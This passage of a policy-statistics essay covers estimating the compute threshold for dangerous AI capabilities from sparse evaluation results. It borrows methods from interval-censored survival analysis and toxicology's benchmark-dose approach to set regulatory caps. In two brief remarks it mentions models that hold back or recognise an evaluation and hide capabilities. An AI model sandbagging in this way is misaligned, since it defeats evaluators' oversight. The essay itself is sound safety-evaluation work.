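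In the same example, the procedure gives the wrong answer if the analyst starts with no probability in the middle band. Step 3 never puts any there, so the estimate settles at a half, zero and a half. The correct estimate has a likelihood about 40% higher. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* describes a check that catches this error. For each band, the analyst takes the recipes whose intervals include it and adds up one divided by the probability that the estimate gives to each interval. If any sum exceeds the number of recipes, the estimate is wrong. Here, four intervals include the middle band and the wrong estimate gives each a probability of a half, so the sum is 8, which exceeds the 6 recipes.

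Even the correct estimate doesn't show where in a stretch a threshold lies. *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) explains that the likelihood depends only on the total probability in each stretch. If a stretch runs from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the data don't favor either end.

### One look at each recipe

Developers seldom publish results for several sizes of model trained with one recipe, so most of the data are current-status data, with one observation per recipe. A positive at x contributes F(x) to the likelihood and a negative contributes 1 − F(x). *Confidence intervals for multiple isotonic regression and other monotone models* (2020) gives the known result that the maximum-likelihood estimate is then an isotonic regression, the non-decreasing sequence that most closely fits the results when negatives are coded as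 0 and positives as 1.

You can find the estimate by hand by writing the results in order of compute and, wherever a higher value comes before a lower one, replacing both with their average. If either value is already an average, the new one is taken over all the results involved. Suppose ten models give 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 1 is a positive. The third to fifth results average to a third and the sixth and seventh to a half, so the estimate is that a third of recipes have the capability at the sizes of the third to fifth models, half at the next two sizes, and all of them from the eighth model on.

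This treats every reversal as a real difference between recipes. If the testers missed the capability in the fourth and fifth models, we could not tell from the ten results.

The running example has no reversals. Without model D, the results are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, so the estimate of F is 0 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 1 at 10²⁶. Turnbull's method gives the same answer, placing all the probability between models C and E. Taken literally, this estimate means that no recipe produces the capability at 10²⁵ and every recipe does at 10²⁶, but it rests on one model at each size. If 95% of recipes produced the capability at 10²⁵, one model in twenty would still lack it, and C could be that model. The usual 95% upper limit on the share of recipes that produce the capability at 10²⁵ is therefore 95%, even though the estimate is zero.

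The standard ways to quantify the estimate's uncertainty don't help much here. *Confidence intervals for the current status model* (2016) builds its intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the estimate on artificial datasets. The simplest version creates these datasets by redrawing the observed results at random, with repeats. No negative lies above a positive in any redraw of our five results, so the redrawn estimates show no variation between recipes.

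In *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data*, Loots and Coolen (2026) calculate lower and upper probabilities instead of a single estimate. In one example, which is close to the AI case, researchers examined mice for lung tumours only once, when each mouse died or was killed. For germ-free mice, the Turnbull estimate of the chance of having no tumour at 400 days was 100%, while Loots and Coolen's bounds ran from 27% to 100%.

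They also simulated 10 to 40 subjects, each inspected two to six times, with no onset observed exactly. The range from Turnbull's estimator alone was too narrow at every sample size. Their own bounds were reliable but wide, on average 0.36 apart with 10 subjects and 0.23 apart with 40. With a gap of 0.36, an estimate might be "between 30% and 66% of recipes". Most AI recipes are inspected fewer times than these simulated subjects were.

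*Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021) cites proofs that the error of the nonparametric estimator shrinks with roughly the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many recipes, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. A regulator can't wait for hundreds of frontier models to get a more precise estimate.

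### One threshold or a distribution of thresholds

C* is a single number by definition, but each result concerns only one recipe. F describes how thresholds vary across recipes, and C* is the lowest of these thresholds, the one for the best recipe. Recipes can differ greatly, as the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5 suggests.

If every developer had the best recipe, all five results in the running example would depend on the same C*. The likelihood would be 1 between C and E and 0 elsewhere, so there would be no distribution to fit. If recipes differ, the positives still bound C* from above, but the negatives are weaker evidence about the best recipe. A regulator who wants to stop every developer needs the lower tail of F, where a handful of models provides the least information.

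With few models, a reasonable compromise is to keep a single C* and count a poor training recipe as another way to miss the capability. Suppose two-thirds of the models trained with at least C* have the capability, and the tests detect it in three-quarters of those. A model above the threshold then tests positive half the time, so the effective sensitivity p is 0.5. The analyst has to state that p covers recipes as well as tests. With dozens of models of known compute, modeling the recipes separately would be better.

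### A log-normal threshold

A parametric model assumes a shape for F and estimates only a few numbers. A natural choice for compute is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the threshold follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. The probability that a recipe has the capability at x FLOP is then

F(x) = Φ((log₁₀ x − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model needs only two numbers, but it also needs data in which positives and negatives overlap. In the running example they don't, so the likelihood is highest when σ is zero and μ is anywhere between 25 and 26. The fit returns the simple interval again, with no spread between recipes.

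The analyst can fix σ instead. With σ = 0.5, about two-thirds of recipes have thresholds within a factor of 3.2 of the median recipe's. Fitting the model to the five results then gives a median threshold of about 3×10²⁵ FLOP, with an approximate 95% interval from 3.7×10²⁴ to 2.8×10²⁶. This interval spans a factor of about 76, compared with 10 for the interval from C to E, even though the calculation still assumes all five tests are correct.

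The lower tail is even less certain. If σ is 0.5 and the median is at its best estimate, one recipe in twenty reaches the capability with less than about 5×10²⁴ FLOP. That figure is 1.2×10²⁵ if σ is 0.25 and about 8×10²³ if σ is 1. A regulator who set the cap at this point would get caps up to 15 times apart from the same five results, depending on σ, which the data don't determine.

Assuming a shape reduces random error when data are scarce. In simulations with 30 subjects reported in *Maximum Approximate Bernstein Likelihood Estimation*, a parametric fit estimated one regression coefficient with 22% lower mean squared error than a fit that left the baseline shape free. With 100 subjects, the advantage was 6%. But a wrong shape can introduce bias that more data won't remove.

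Withana Gamage, Chaudari and colleagues (2018) offer a compromise in *A proportional hazards model for interval-censored data subject to instantaneous failures*, building the curve from monotone splines, which are smooth pieces joined together so that the curve can only rise. A cubic spline with five knots (the points where the pieces begin and end) has six coefficients to estimate, but the running example has only five usable results, so a spline doesn't solve the problem for a handful of models either.

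### Allowing for wrong tests

Diagnoses made at regular medical visits can be wrong, so the first positive one may come before the disease begins or long after. Deng, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis of interval-censored data subject to inaccurate diagnoses*, handle this by considering every interval between visits in which the disease could have begun. For each interval, they calculate how probable the observed sequence of diagnoses would be if the disease had begun then, multiply that by the probability that it did, and add up the results.

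To apply this to compute, let the tested models divide the scale into gaps, and let w_k be the probability, before any tests, that C* lies in gap k. If C* is in that gap, models below the gap lack the capability and models above it have it. The probability of the results is then a product with one factor for each tested model:

- a model above the gap contributes p if it tested positive and 1 − p if negative;
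- a model below the gap contributes q if it tested negative and 1 − q if positive.

M_k denotes this product. The likelihood is the sum of w_k × M_k over all gaps, and each gap's share of the sum is the posterior probability that C* lies there. If p and q are both 1, only the gaps that fit every result have nonzero posterior probability, which gives the simple interval again. If p + q = 1, a positive is equally likely whether or not the model has the capability, so the tests provide no information.

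Deng and colleagues tested their method on 500 simulated patients with six scheduled visits each. They compared it with the usual practice of placing onset between the first positive diagnosis and the visit before it. In the setting with p = 0.9, q = 0.6 and an autopsy for every patient who died, their 95% confidence intervals for one risk factor's effect on the disease contained the true value in about 95% of runs, compared with 2.7% for the usual practice. The usual practice underestimated the true effect of 0.5 by 0.38 on average. With 1,000 patients, its intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so their coverage fell to zero.

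These figures are for a regression coefficient rather than the date of onset, and the errors are in the opposite direction from those expected in AI. Specificity was low, so many first positives were false and the disease seemed to start too early. In dangerous-capability evaluations, missed capabilities are probably more common than false positives, so the first positive would come too late. The simulations are still good evidence that treating the first positive as correct can make a method's stated confidence meaningless, but they don't show how large the error is for compute thresholds.

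Deng and colleagues also assumed that p and q were known from earlier studies, and they warn that wrong values produce biased estimates.

### Why one test per model can't reveal p

Suppose testers examine twenty models of similar size once each and find the capability in eight. Eight models may have it and the tests never miss, or sixteen may have it and the tests miss half the time. Both explanations predict eight positives, so we can't tell from these results which is right. Testing models of different sizes doesn't remove the ambiguity. Assuming no false positives, the expected share of positives at x FLOP is p × F(x), where F(x) is the share of models that have the capability and p is the chance that a test detects it, so a low share can still mean a small F or a small p.

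We could estimate p directly from a group of models that certainly have the capability, as the share that test positive. The largest models might qualify, but there are few of them. Sensitivity may also differ for smaller models, which matter most for the lower end of the interval.

Gu, Ma and Balasubramanian (2015) faced the same problem in *Semiparametric time to event models in the presence of error-prone, self-reported outcomes*, using data from 152,830 women who reported once a year whether they had diabetes. The study stopped asking after the first yes, so no later answer could contradict it. They write that p and q can't be estimated together with the quantities of interest under that design. AI evaluations can produce the same kind of record if a developer finds a capability in one model and then assumes, without testing, that the next model has it too.

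Gu and colleagues describe two designs that solve the problem: testing on a schedule fixed in advance, regardless of earlier results, or also giving some of the subjects a perfect test. In simulations by Deng and colleagues, autopsies served as the perfect test. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the estimated effect of the risk factor had a standard deviation of 0.30 without autopsies and 0.20 when everyone who died, about a third of the patients, was autopsied. For AI, the nearest equivalent to an autopsy is an exhaustive, well-funded elicitation campaign on a few older models.

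Ecologists use occupancy models, which MacKenzie and colleagues introduced in 2002, to estimate from repeated visits how many sites a species occupies when surveyors often overlook it. The same reasoning works for AI if two teams test each of the twenty models independently. Suppose both teams find the capability in four models, only one team finds it in another four, and neither finds it in the remaining twelve. If there are no false positives, all eight models where it was found have it. If each team has probability p of finding the capability in a model that has it, both find it with probability p² and exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p). The two groups are the same size, so we estimate p by setting these probabilities equal, which gives 2/3. Both teams would then miss one capable model in nine, so the best estimate is that nine of the twenty have the capability.

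This works only if the teams fail for different reasons. If both use the same weak scaffold, they will miss the capability in the same models, so their results will agree and the estimate of p will be too high. An analyst therefore learns more from a second team with different tools than from a rerun of the same test. Both teams must also test the same version of the model, since an update between tests could add the capability.

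### The posterior for the running example

We use the compute of models A to F before any correction for date or elicitation. We leave out the undecided result on model D, but D's compute still marks a boundary between gaps. We first assume that the positive results are certainly right (q = 1), so C* is no higher than model E's compute. We give each of the five remaining gaps a prior probability of 20%.

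If C* is in one of the two gaps between C and E, the tests of A, B and C are all correct. If it is between B and C, the testers missed one capability, which has probability 1 − p. Between A and B they missed two, and at or below A they missed three. The positive results on E and F multiply every gap by the same p², so they cancel. The probability that C* lies at or below C is therefore

(m + m² + m³) / (m + m² + m³ + 2), where m = 1 − p

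| Where C* lies (FLOP) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5, with one shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at or below 10²⁴ (A) | under 0.1% | 4% | 13% | 14% |
| 10²⁴ to 3×10²⁴ (B) | 0.5% | 9% | 16% | 14% |
| 3×10²⁴ to 10²⁵ (C) | 5% | 17% | 20% | 14% |
| 10²⁵ to 3×10²⁵ (D) | 47% | 35% | 25% | 29% |
| 3×10²⁵ to 10²⁶ (E) | 47% | 35% | 25% | 29% |
| **Total at or below C** | **5%** | **30%** | **49%** | **43%** |

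Before the tests, the probability that C* was at or below C was 60%, because three of the five gaps lie there. Three negatives reduce it to 5% if the tests are good, to 30% if their sensitivity p is 0.5, and only to 49% if p is 0.2. In the last case, a cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would have about an even chance of permitting a dangerous model.

The last column drops the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose the testers used the same tools for all three tests, so the tests either all work or all fail, with equal probability. Missing all three capabilities is then as likely as missing one, which raises the 30% to 43%. In this case, the negative results on A and B add no evidence beyond the negative result on C.

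Retesting model C is the most efficient way to lower the figure. If a second team with different tools also finds nothing in C, and p is 0.5 for both teams, the figure falls from 30% to 18%. Retesting A and B as well lowers it only to 14%. Model C matters most because the testers must have missed its capability in every scenario where C* is at or below 10²⁵.

The positive results can be wrong too. To allow for this, we add two more gaps, between E and F and above F, and set the specificity q below 1. With equal weights on all seven gaps, p = 0.5 and q = 0.95, the probability that C* lies at or below C is 31%, and the probability that it lies above E is 4%. The lower end of the interval is more than eight times as likely to be wrong as the upper end, although the table of results displays them in the same way. The difference is smaller when the tests give more false positives. If q is 0.8,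 as it might be for a question set that a harmless model can pass, the probabilities are 33% and 15%.

### How much the prior weights matter

Equal weights are a defensible choice here because each bounded gap is about half an order of magnitude wide, so weighting the gaps equally treats equal ratios of compute as equally likely. Loots and Coolen build on a related rule by Hill, which gives the next observation an equal chance of falling in any gap between earlier ones. Hill's rule doesn't justify our weights, though, because our gaps lie between model sizes that developers chose, not between observed values of the same quantity.

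The lowest gap is the hardest to handle because it covers everything below 10²⁴ FLOP. If the analyst thinks C* can't be that low and removes the gap, the 30% figure for p = 0.5 falls to 27%. If the analyst instead adds two more gaps below A with the same weight, the figure rises to 36%. This choice affects the result, but less than changing p from 0.9 to 0.2 does.

Leaving out model D amounts to assuming that an undecided result is equally likely whether or not the model has the capability, but developers' doubts usually have some basis. If D's result is twice as likely for a capable model, the 30% rises to 37%. Using this ratio would be a way to give modest weight to wording such as "likely crossed" or "treating as High" without coding it as a positive.

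### Counting the elicitation gap once

On the original compute scale, p has to cover every reason why testers miss a capability, including weak elicitation. Dividing the compute values of the negative findings by g, the compute-equivalent gain, already allows for weak elicitation, so p should then cover only other causes, such as too few attempts, scoring errors or a model that holds back.

Suppose p is 0.5 overall but would be 0.9 if the testers elicited the model as well as the attacker could. Dividing by g = 5 moves model C from 10²⁵ to 2×10²⁴ FLOP and leaves E at 10²⁶. If each half order of magnitude between C and E gets the same weight as each gap below C, then with p = 0.9 the probability that C* is at or below 2×10²⁴ is 3%. An analyst who divided by g but still used p = 0.5 would get 20%, and might recommend a much lower cap than the evidence supports.

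Where there is a choice, g describes a steady shortfall in elicitation better than a constant p does. Such a shortfall hides the capability only in models between C* and g times C*, while a constant p gives every model above C* the same chance of detection. A constant p better suits accidents that could happen with any model, like a broken tool or an unlucky run.

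## Reporting a range when the tests' sensitivity is unknown

Developers almost never publish the sensitivity of their tests, and researchers have measured the gains from better elicitation mostly on harmless benchmarks. An analyst who knows neither p nor g can still defend a range by working out which values of C* fit the results for each p and g that a reasonable reader might accept. The analyst should also state which extra assumptions would narrow the range. Statisticians call this partial identification. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) describes it as finding which values of a quantity are compatible with the data, given the constraints of the model.

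### What holds for any sensitivity

In the running example, model E's success puts C* at or below 10²⁶ FLOP, whether the tests catch 90% of capable models or 2%, as long as the success was genuine. But if p could be anything, the failures of A, B and C put no lower limit on C*, because tests that never detect the capability would have given the same results. A lower limit based on last year's models also needs a ceiling on a, the yearly efficiency gain. Without one, even a year-old model's failure on a perfect test puts no lower limit on today's threshold.

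*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) addresses a related problem, estimating what share of people had caught the virus early in the pandemic. Positive swabs were almost always right, but negative ones often weren't, and by 6 April laboratories had tested only about 0.5% of people in Illinois. The positives gave a lower bound. For an upper bound, Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected, and that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, most of whom had symptoms or a known contact. Under these assumptions, the infection rate in Illinois was between 0.1% and 51.7%. Without the second assumption, the range would have been more than 99 percentage points wide.

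Even a range this wide can rule out some beliefs. In Italy, 12.5% of confirmed cases had died, but the same method showed that at most 8.6% of all infected people had.

Stronger assumptions would have given a narrower but less credible range, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He and Molinari also criticise the usual sensitivity analysis, which calculates a point estimate under each of several strong, unrealistic assumptions. A table of results for p = 0.9, p = 0.5 and p = 0.2 has this weakness because each column treats p as known exactly. Assuming only that p is at least 0.8 is easier to defend.

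### The range as a function of p and g

A negative finding supports a lower bound on C* only if p is high enough. If C* were at or below model A's compute, the testers would have missed the capability in A, B and C, which has probability (1 − p)³ if the misses are independent. We can reject this at the usual 5% level if p is at least 0.63. We can reject a C* at or below B's compute if (1 − p)² is under 5%, which requires p to be at least 0.78. For C's compute, p must be at least 0.95. This calculation uses no prior weights on C*.

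The table combines these floors with three ceilings on g. As before, A to C are a year old and a = 3. Because g already covers weak elicitation, p covers only the other reasons for a miss.

| Assumed floor on p | Lower end if g is 1 (FLOP) | if g is at most 5 | if g is at most 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.3×10²⁴ | 6.7×10²³ | 1.7×10²³ |
| 0.78 | 10²⁴ | 2×10²³ | 5×10²² |
| 0.63 | 3.3×10²³ | 6.7×10²² | 1.7×10²² |
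| lower | none | none | none |

The upper end is 10²⁶ in every cell. Each range contains all the ranges above it and to its left, so a sceptic can find the cell whose assumptions she accepts and see how much wider her range is. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses the same structure. Its "sensitivity radius" measures how badly an assumption fails, and its intervals can only widen as the radius grows. If the tests share a single cause of failure, the two middle rows also become "none".

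A developer might prefer to offer an assurance such as "a model that we clear is 95% likely to be harmless". This is a predictive value, and it depends on how many models of that size are dangerous, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) bounds sensitivity instead, because a researcher can do that without already having an opinion about how common the infection is.

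The analyst also has to say what counts as a miss. *Position* (2025) sets out four theories of how a model's ability produces its test scores and shows that their results are incomparable. On the classical theory, estimating ability from scores is trivial. On a second theory, scores also shift with the wording of the questions, so the same scores no longer determine ability if nobody knows how users would word them. If a model fails a question as written but would pass a rephrased version, the failure is a miss on the second theory and may be a correct negative on the first.

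### When to ask experts for a prior

The table doesn't show which cell is most likely, and a regulator may need to know. Experts can provide a Bayesian prior for p to weight the cells. This is better than the table alone when the experts know something that the published results leave out, for example because they have run the same tests on models known to have the capability. If their opinions come from reading the same system cards, the prior counts that evidence twice.

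Suppose the experts think p is equally likely to be 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2. With equal weights on the gaps between models, and before any correction for date or elicitation, the probability that C* is at or below model C's compute is 15%. That is lower than the 28% we get by averaging the answers for the three values of p, because the tests caught both E and F, which would be unlikely at p = 0.2. But the 15% figure assumes that p is the same for large and small models. If E and F were easier to catch, their results are no evidence about p for model C, and the figure is 33%. Both figures use the same prior, so the analyst should publish the assumption about p along with it.

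*Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority, estimates a harmful dose from a dataset with little information about low doses. With uninformative priors, the upper end of the interval was more than 70 times the lower end. Informative priors narrowed the interval, but a prior centred on the wrong dose could bias the estimate. The guidance lets experts set a prior by giving a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and saying how sure they are of the most likely one. It advises against adding an informative prior after seeing that the interval is too wide. That advice seems right for compute thresholds too, because the people who commission the estimate may be hoping for a particular cap.

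### The highest dose without an effect

The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which toxicologists long relied on, has the same flaw as the largest ruled-out model. Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses of a substance and look for harm. The NOAEL is the highest tested dose at which they find no significant harmful effect, and regulators traditionally used it to derive safe intakes for people.

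A weak study finds fewer effects. Suppose a certain dose harms 10% of animals and untreated animals stay healthy. A group of ten has a 35% chance of containing no harmed animals, while a group of fifty has a 0.5% chance. The smaller study is therefore more likely to report this dose, or a higher one, as the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Studies with low power do tend to give higher NOAELs, as More and colleagues confirm. If no dose produces a significant effect, the highest dose tested becomes the NOAEL, however few animals the researchers used. For yes-or-no outcomes such as tumours, the undetected effect at the NOAEL can exceed 10%.

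EFSA has preferred the benchmark dose since 2009. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a small but relevant response, such as a 10% extra risk of a tumour.
2. Fit dose–response curves to the results at all doses, and estimate the dose that produces the chosen response.
3. Take the lower end of the interval around that dose, the BMDL, as the starting point for regulation.

A weak study now gives a wider interval and so usually a lower BMDL. The BMDL can then be far below the true benchmark dose, but it still means that the effect at the BMDL is unlikely to exceed the chosen response. According to *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies*, however, the NOAEL is still the usual starting point for pesticides, and an EU regulation requires it. Where NOAELs are used, regulators can set a minimum study size. For example, *Specific effects on the reproductive function including fertility*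 accepts short studies only if they have at least ten animals of each sex per group.

Regulators then add a safety margin, by default dividing by 100. EFSA interprets this as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, trace the 100 to a proposal that an international expert committee adopted in 1958, and note that the explanation of it as two factors of 10 came later. They still recommend using 100, but want an international group to review its basis.

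If training compute is the dose, model C's compute is the NOAEL and model E's is the lowest dose with an observed effect. Few attempts and weak elicitation correspond to small test groups, and g corresponds to the factor for differences between animals and people, since it converts a result for testers into one for attackers. As in toxicology, weaker testing should lower the permitted amount, but the factor of 100 should not carry over because it wasn't derived from anything to do with AI.

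The comparison has other limits. Each dose group contains many similar animals, but each compute level in the running example has only one model, and repeated attempts with that model are more like examining the same rat again. C* falls as training methods improve, while a poison's toxicity stays the same. A model might also recognise an evaluation and hide its capabilities, whereas a rat can't recognise a toxicity study and hide its symptoms.

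Toxicology's rules of thumb also rest on large databases. When every dose in a study causes harm, Bennekou and colleagues recommend dividing the lowest dose by the spacing between doses. They could check this rule against hundreds of studies. When doses were up to four times apart, the lowest harmful dose was on average 2.6 to 2.8 times the NOAEL. Applying the rule to model E would put the no-effect level at about 3×10²⁵ FLOP, the compute used for model D, which nobody has cleared. There is no comparable database of AI models to show how often that would be a mistake.

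### From a range to a cap

Choosing a cap from the range means weighing the harm from a dangerous model against the cost of forbidding harmless ones. Let K be the loss from permitting a dangerous model, measured in units of the loss from forbidding one harmless model size. Lowering the cap from C's size to B's helps if C* lies between them, and costs one harmless size if C* is above C. It is worth doing if

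K > P(C* above C) / P(C* between B and C)

The table applies this rule to each step, using the posterior probabilities for the uncorrected running example.

| Lower the cap | Worth it at p = 0.9 if K is above | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 3×10²⁵ to 10²⁵ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| from 10²⁵ to 3×10²⁴ | 20 | 4 | 2.5 |
| from 3×10²⁴ to 10²⁴ | 210 | 10 | 4.4 |

If K is 15, the cap depends on the tests' sensitivity and is 10²⁵ at p = 0.9 and 10²⁴ or lower at p = 0.5. If K is 1,000, the cap is at most 10²⁴ even with good tests, and how much lower it should be depends on the prior weight below model A, where there are no results. An analyst who recommends "the safe end of the range" without stating K is therefore making a decision that belongs to the regulator.

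K should include the chance that anyone misuses the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, the harm from each success, and an exposure factor. The exposure factor can be above 1 when anyone can download the model, which matters here because a cap on training doesn't stop a developer from publishing the weights. The paper's cyber values are illustrative, and it sets no quantitative limit for biology. For biology, a regulator can at best say which caps correspond to which values of K.

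One way to choose a cap without probabilities is to minimise the largest possible regret, the difference between the loss from the chosen cap and the loss from the best cap in hindsight. If K is larger than the number of model sizes in the range, this rule always gives the lower end. It does not help when the range has no lower end.

The main argument for a conservative cap is that a regulator can later raise a cap that was too low but can't recall a published model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, go further and would halt development unless the developer's assumptions about its tests hold with very high probability. One of those assumptions is that warning signs appear at noticeably less compute than the dangerous capability. They think nobody can currently justify this, because nobody can predict the size of the gap or whether it exists. If they are right, a modest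 improvement in methods may make a cap just below C* unsafe without warning. But their rule is very demanding, since they themselves see no clear way to justify assuming full elicitation for harm that a model causes on its own initiative.

The opposing argument is that cautious assumptions multiply. Suppose an analyst takes the cautious value of every input for model C, setting its compute to a tenth of the estimate, g to 20 and a to 60. The lower end of the range drops to 8×10²⁰ FLOP, 800 times lower than with the middle values. A cap there would prohibit any training run longer than about fourteen hours on sixteen H100 chips. If each cautious value had a 5% chance of being needed and the errors were independent, all three would be needed once in 8,000 cases. Such a cap would ban a great deal of harmless work, and inspectors would have to monitor far more computers.

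Toxicology offers this side some support. More and colleagues flag an interval for expert review if its upper end is more than 50 times its lower end, and the running example's corrected interval spans a factor of 150. Regulators may then start from the most likely dose or the NOAEL instead of the BMDL, as long as they also publish the interval. But More and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-off lacks a theoretical statistical basis. The fallback would also be worse for AI, because weak testing inflates the equivalent of the NOAEL.

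The case for setting the cap below the largest ruled-out model seems strong and doesn't depend on the exact value of K, because any K above 4 is enough at p = 0.5. There is little reason to combine all the worst values at once. An explicit margin below a lower end calculated from plausible values is a better way to add caution, because readers can see the margin and argue about it.

Manski (2026) warns in *Manski Acceptance speech Frontiers Award 18th edition* that policy analysis with "incredible certitude" fails to recognise the value of research that improves knowledge. A cap published as a single number has the same problem, because readers can't tell from it which test would justify changing the cap.

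### What evaluators would have to publish

The table lists the disclosures that would narrow the range, with their effect on the running example.

| Disclosure | What it helps to settle | Effect on the range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and successes on each task | p | If a capable model succeeds in 10% of attempts, ten attempts give a p of 0.65 at best, and thirty give 0.96. That moves the lower end from the third row of the p and g table to the first, a tenfold rise. |
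| Budgets for tokens, time and money, with the score at each | g | If the score was still rising at the largest budget, the column for g = 1 is out of reach. |
| The measured elicitation gap, including results on a model known to have the capability | g and p | Cutting the ceiling on g from 20 to 5 raises the lower end fourfold. |
| Both bars, rule-out and rule-in | the outcome code | Readers can see which bar model D was nearer to. |
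| Training compute, with the counting rule | c | For a model with a Speculative estimate, this removes a spread of about 1,000. |
| Retests of older models with current methods | p and g | If a second team with different tools also clears C, the floor on p for the top row falls from 0.95 to 0.78. |

The version of the model tested matters as much as the numbers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. Meta's public account of its weapons-risk tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence reporting no "meaningful uplift", and it didn't state which version Meta had tested. Without that detail, the result can't support a lower bound on C*.

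Some of this information could help an attacker. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies publish at least whether a model crossed each threshold, and give the full methods and results to government bodies. Attempt counts, budgets and training compute reveal little about how to make a weapon, so security is a poor reason to withhold them. Developers may still have commercial reasons to do so.

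EFSA's reporting rules are a usable template. They require the number of affected animals and the total number tested at each dose, the reason for the chosen response level, the priors, and the interval to two significant figures. Barnett and Thiergart would add a list of the developer's assumptions, with a justification for each and a review by outside experts.

A regulator could also copy the incentive in the benchmark dose. If a developer reports a negative finding without publishing its attempts, the regulator would put the finding in the bottom row, where it supports no lower end for the range. Developers who want a higher cap would then have a reason to test harder and publish what they did.
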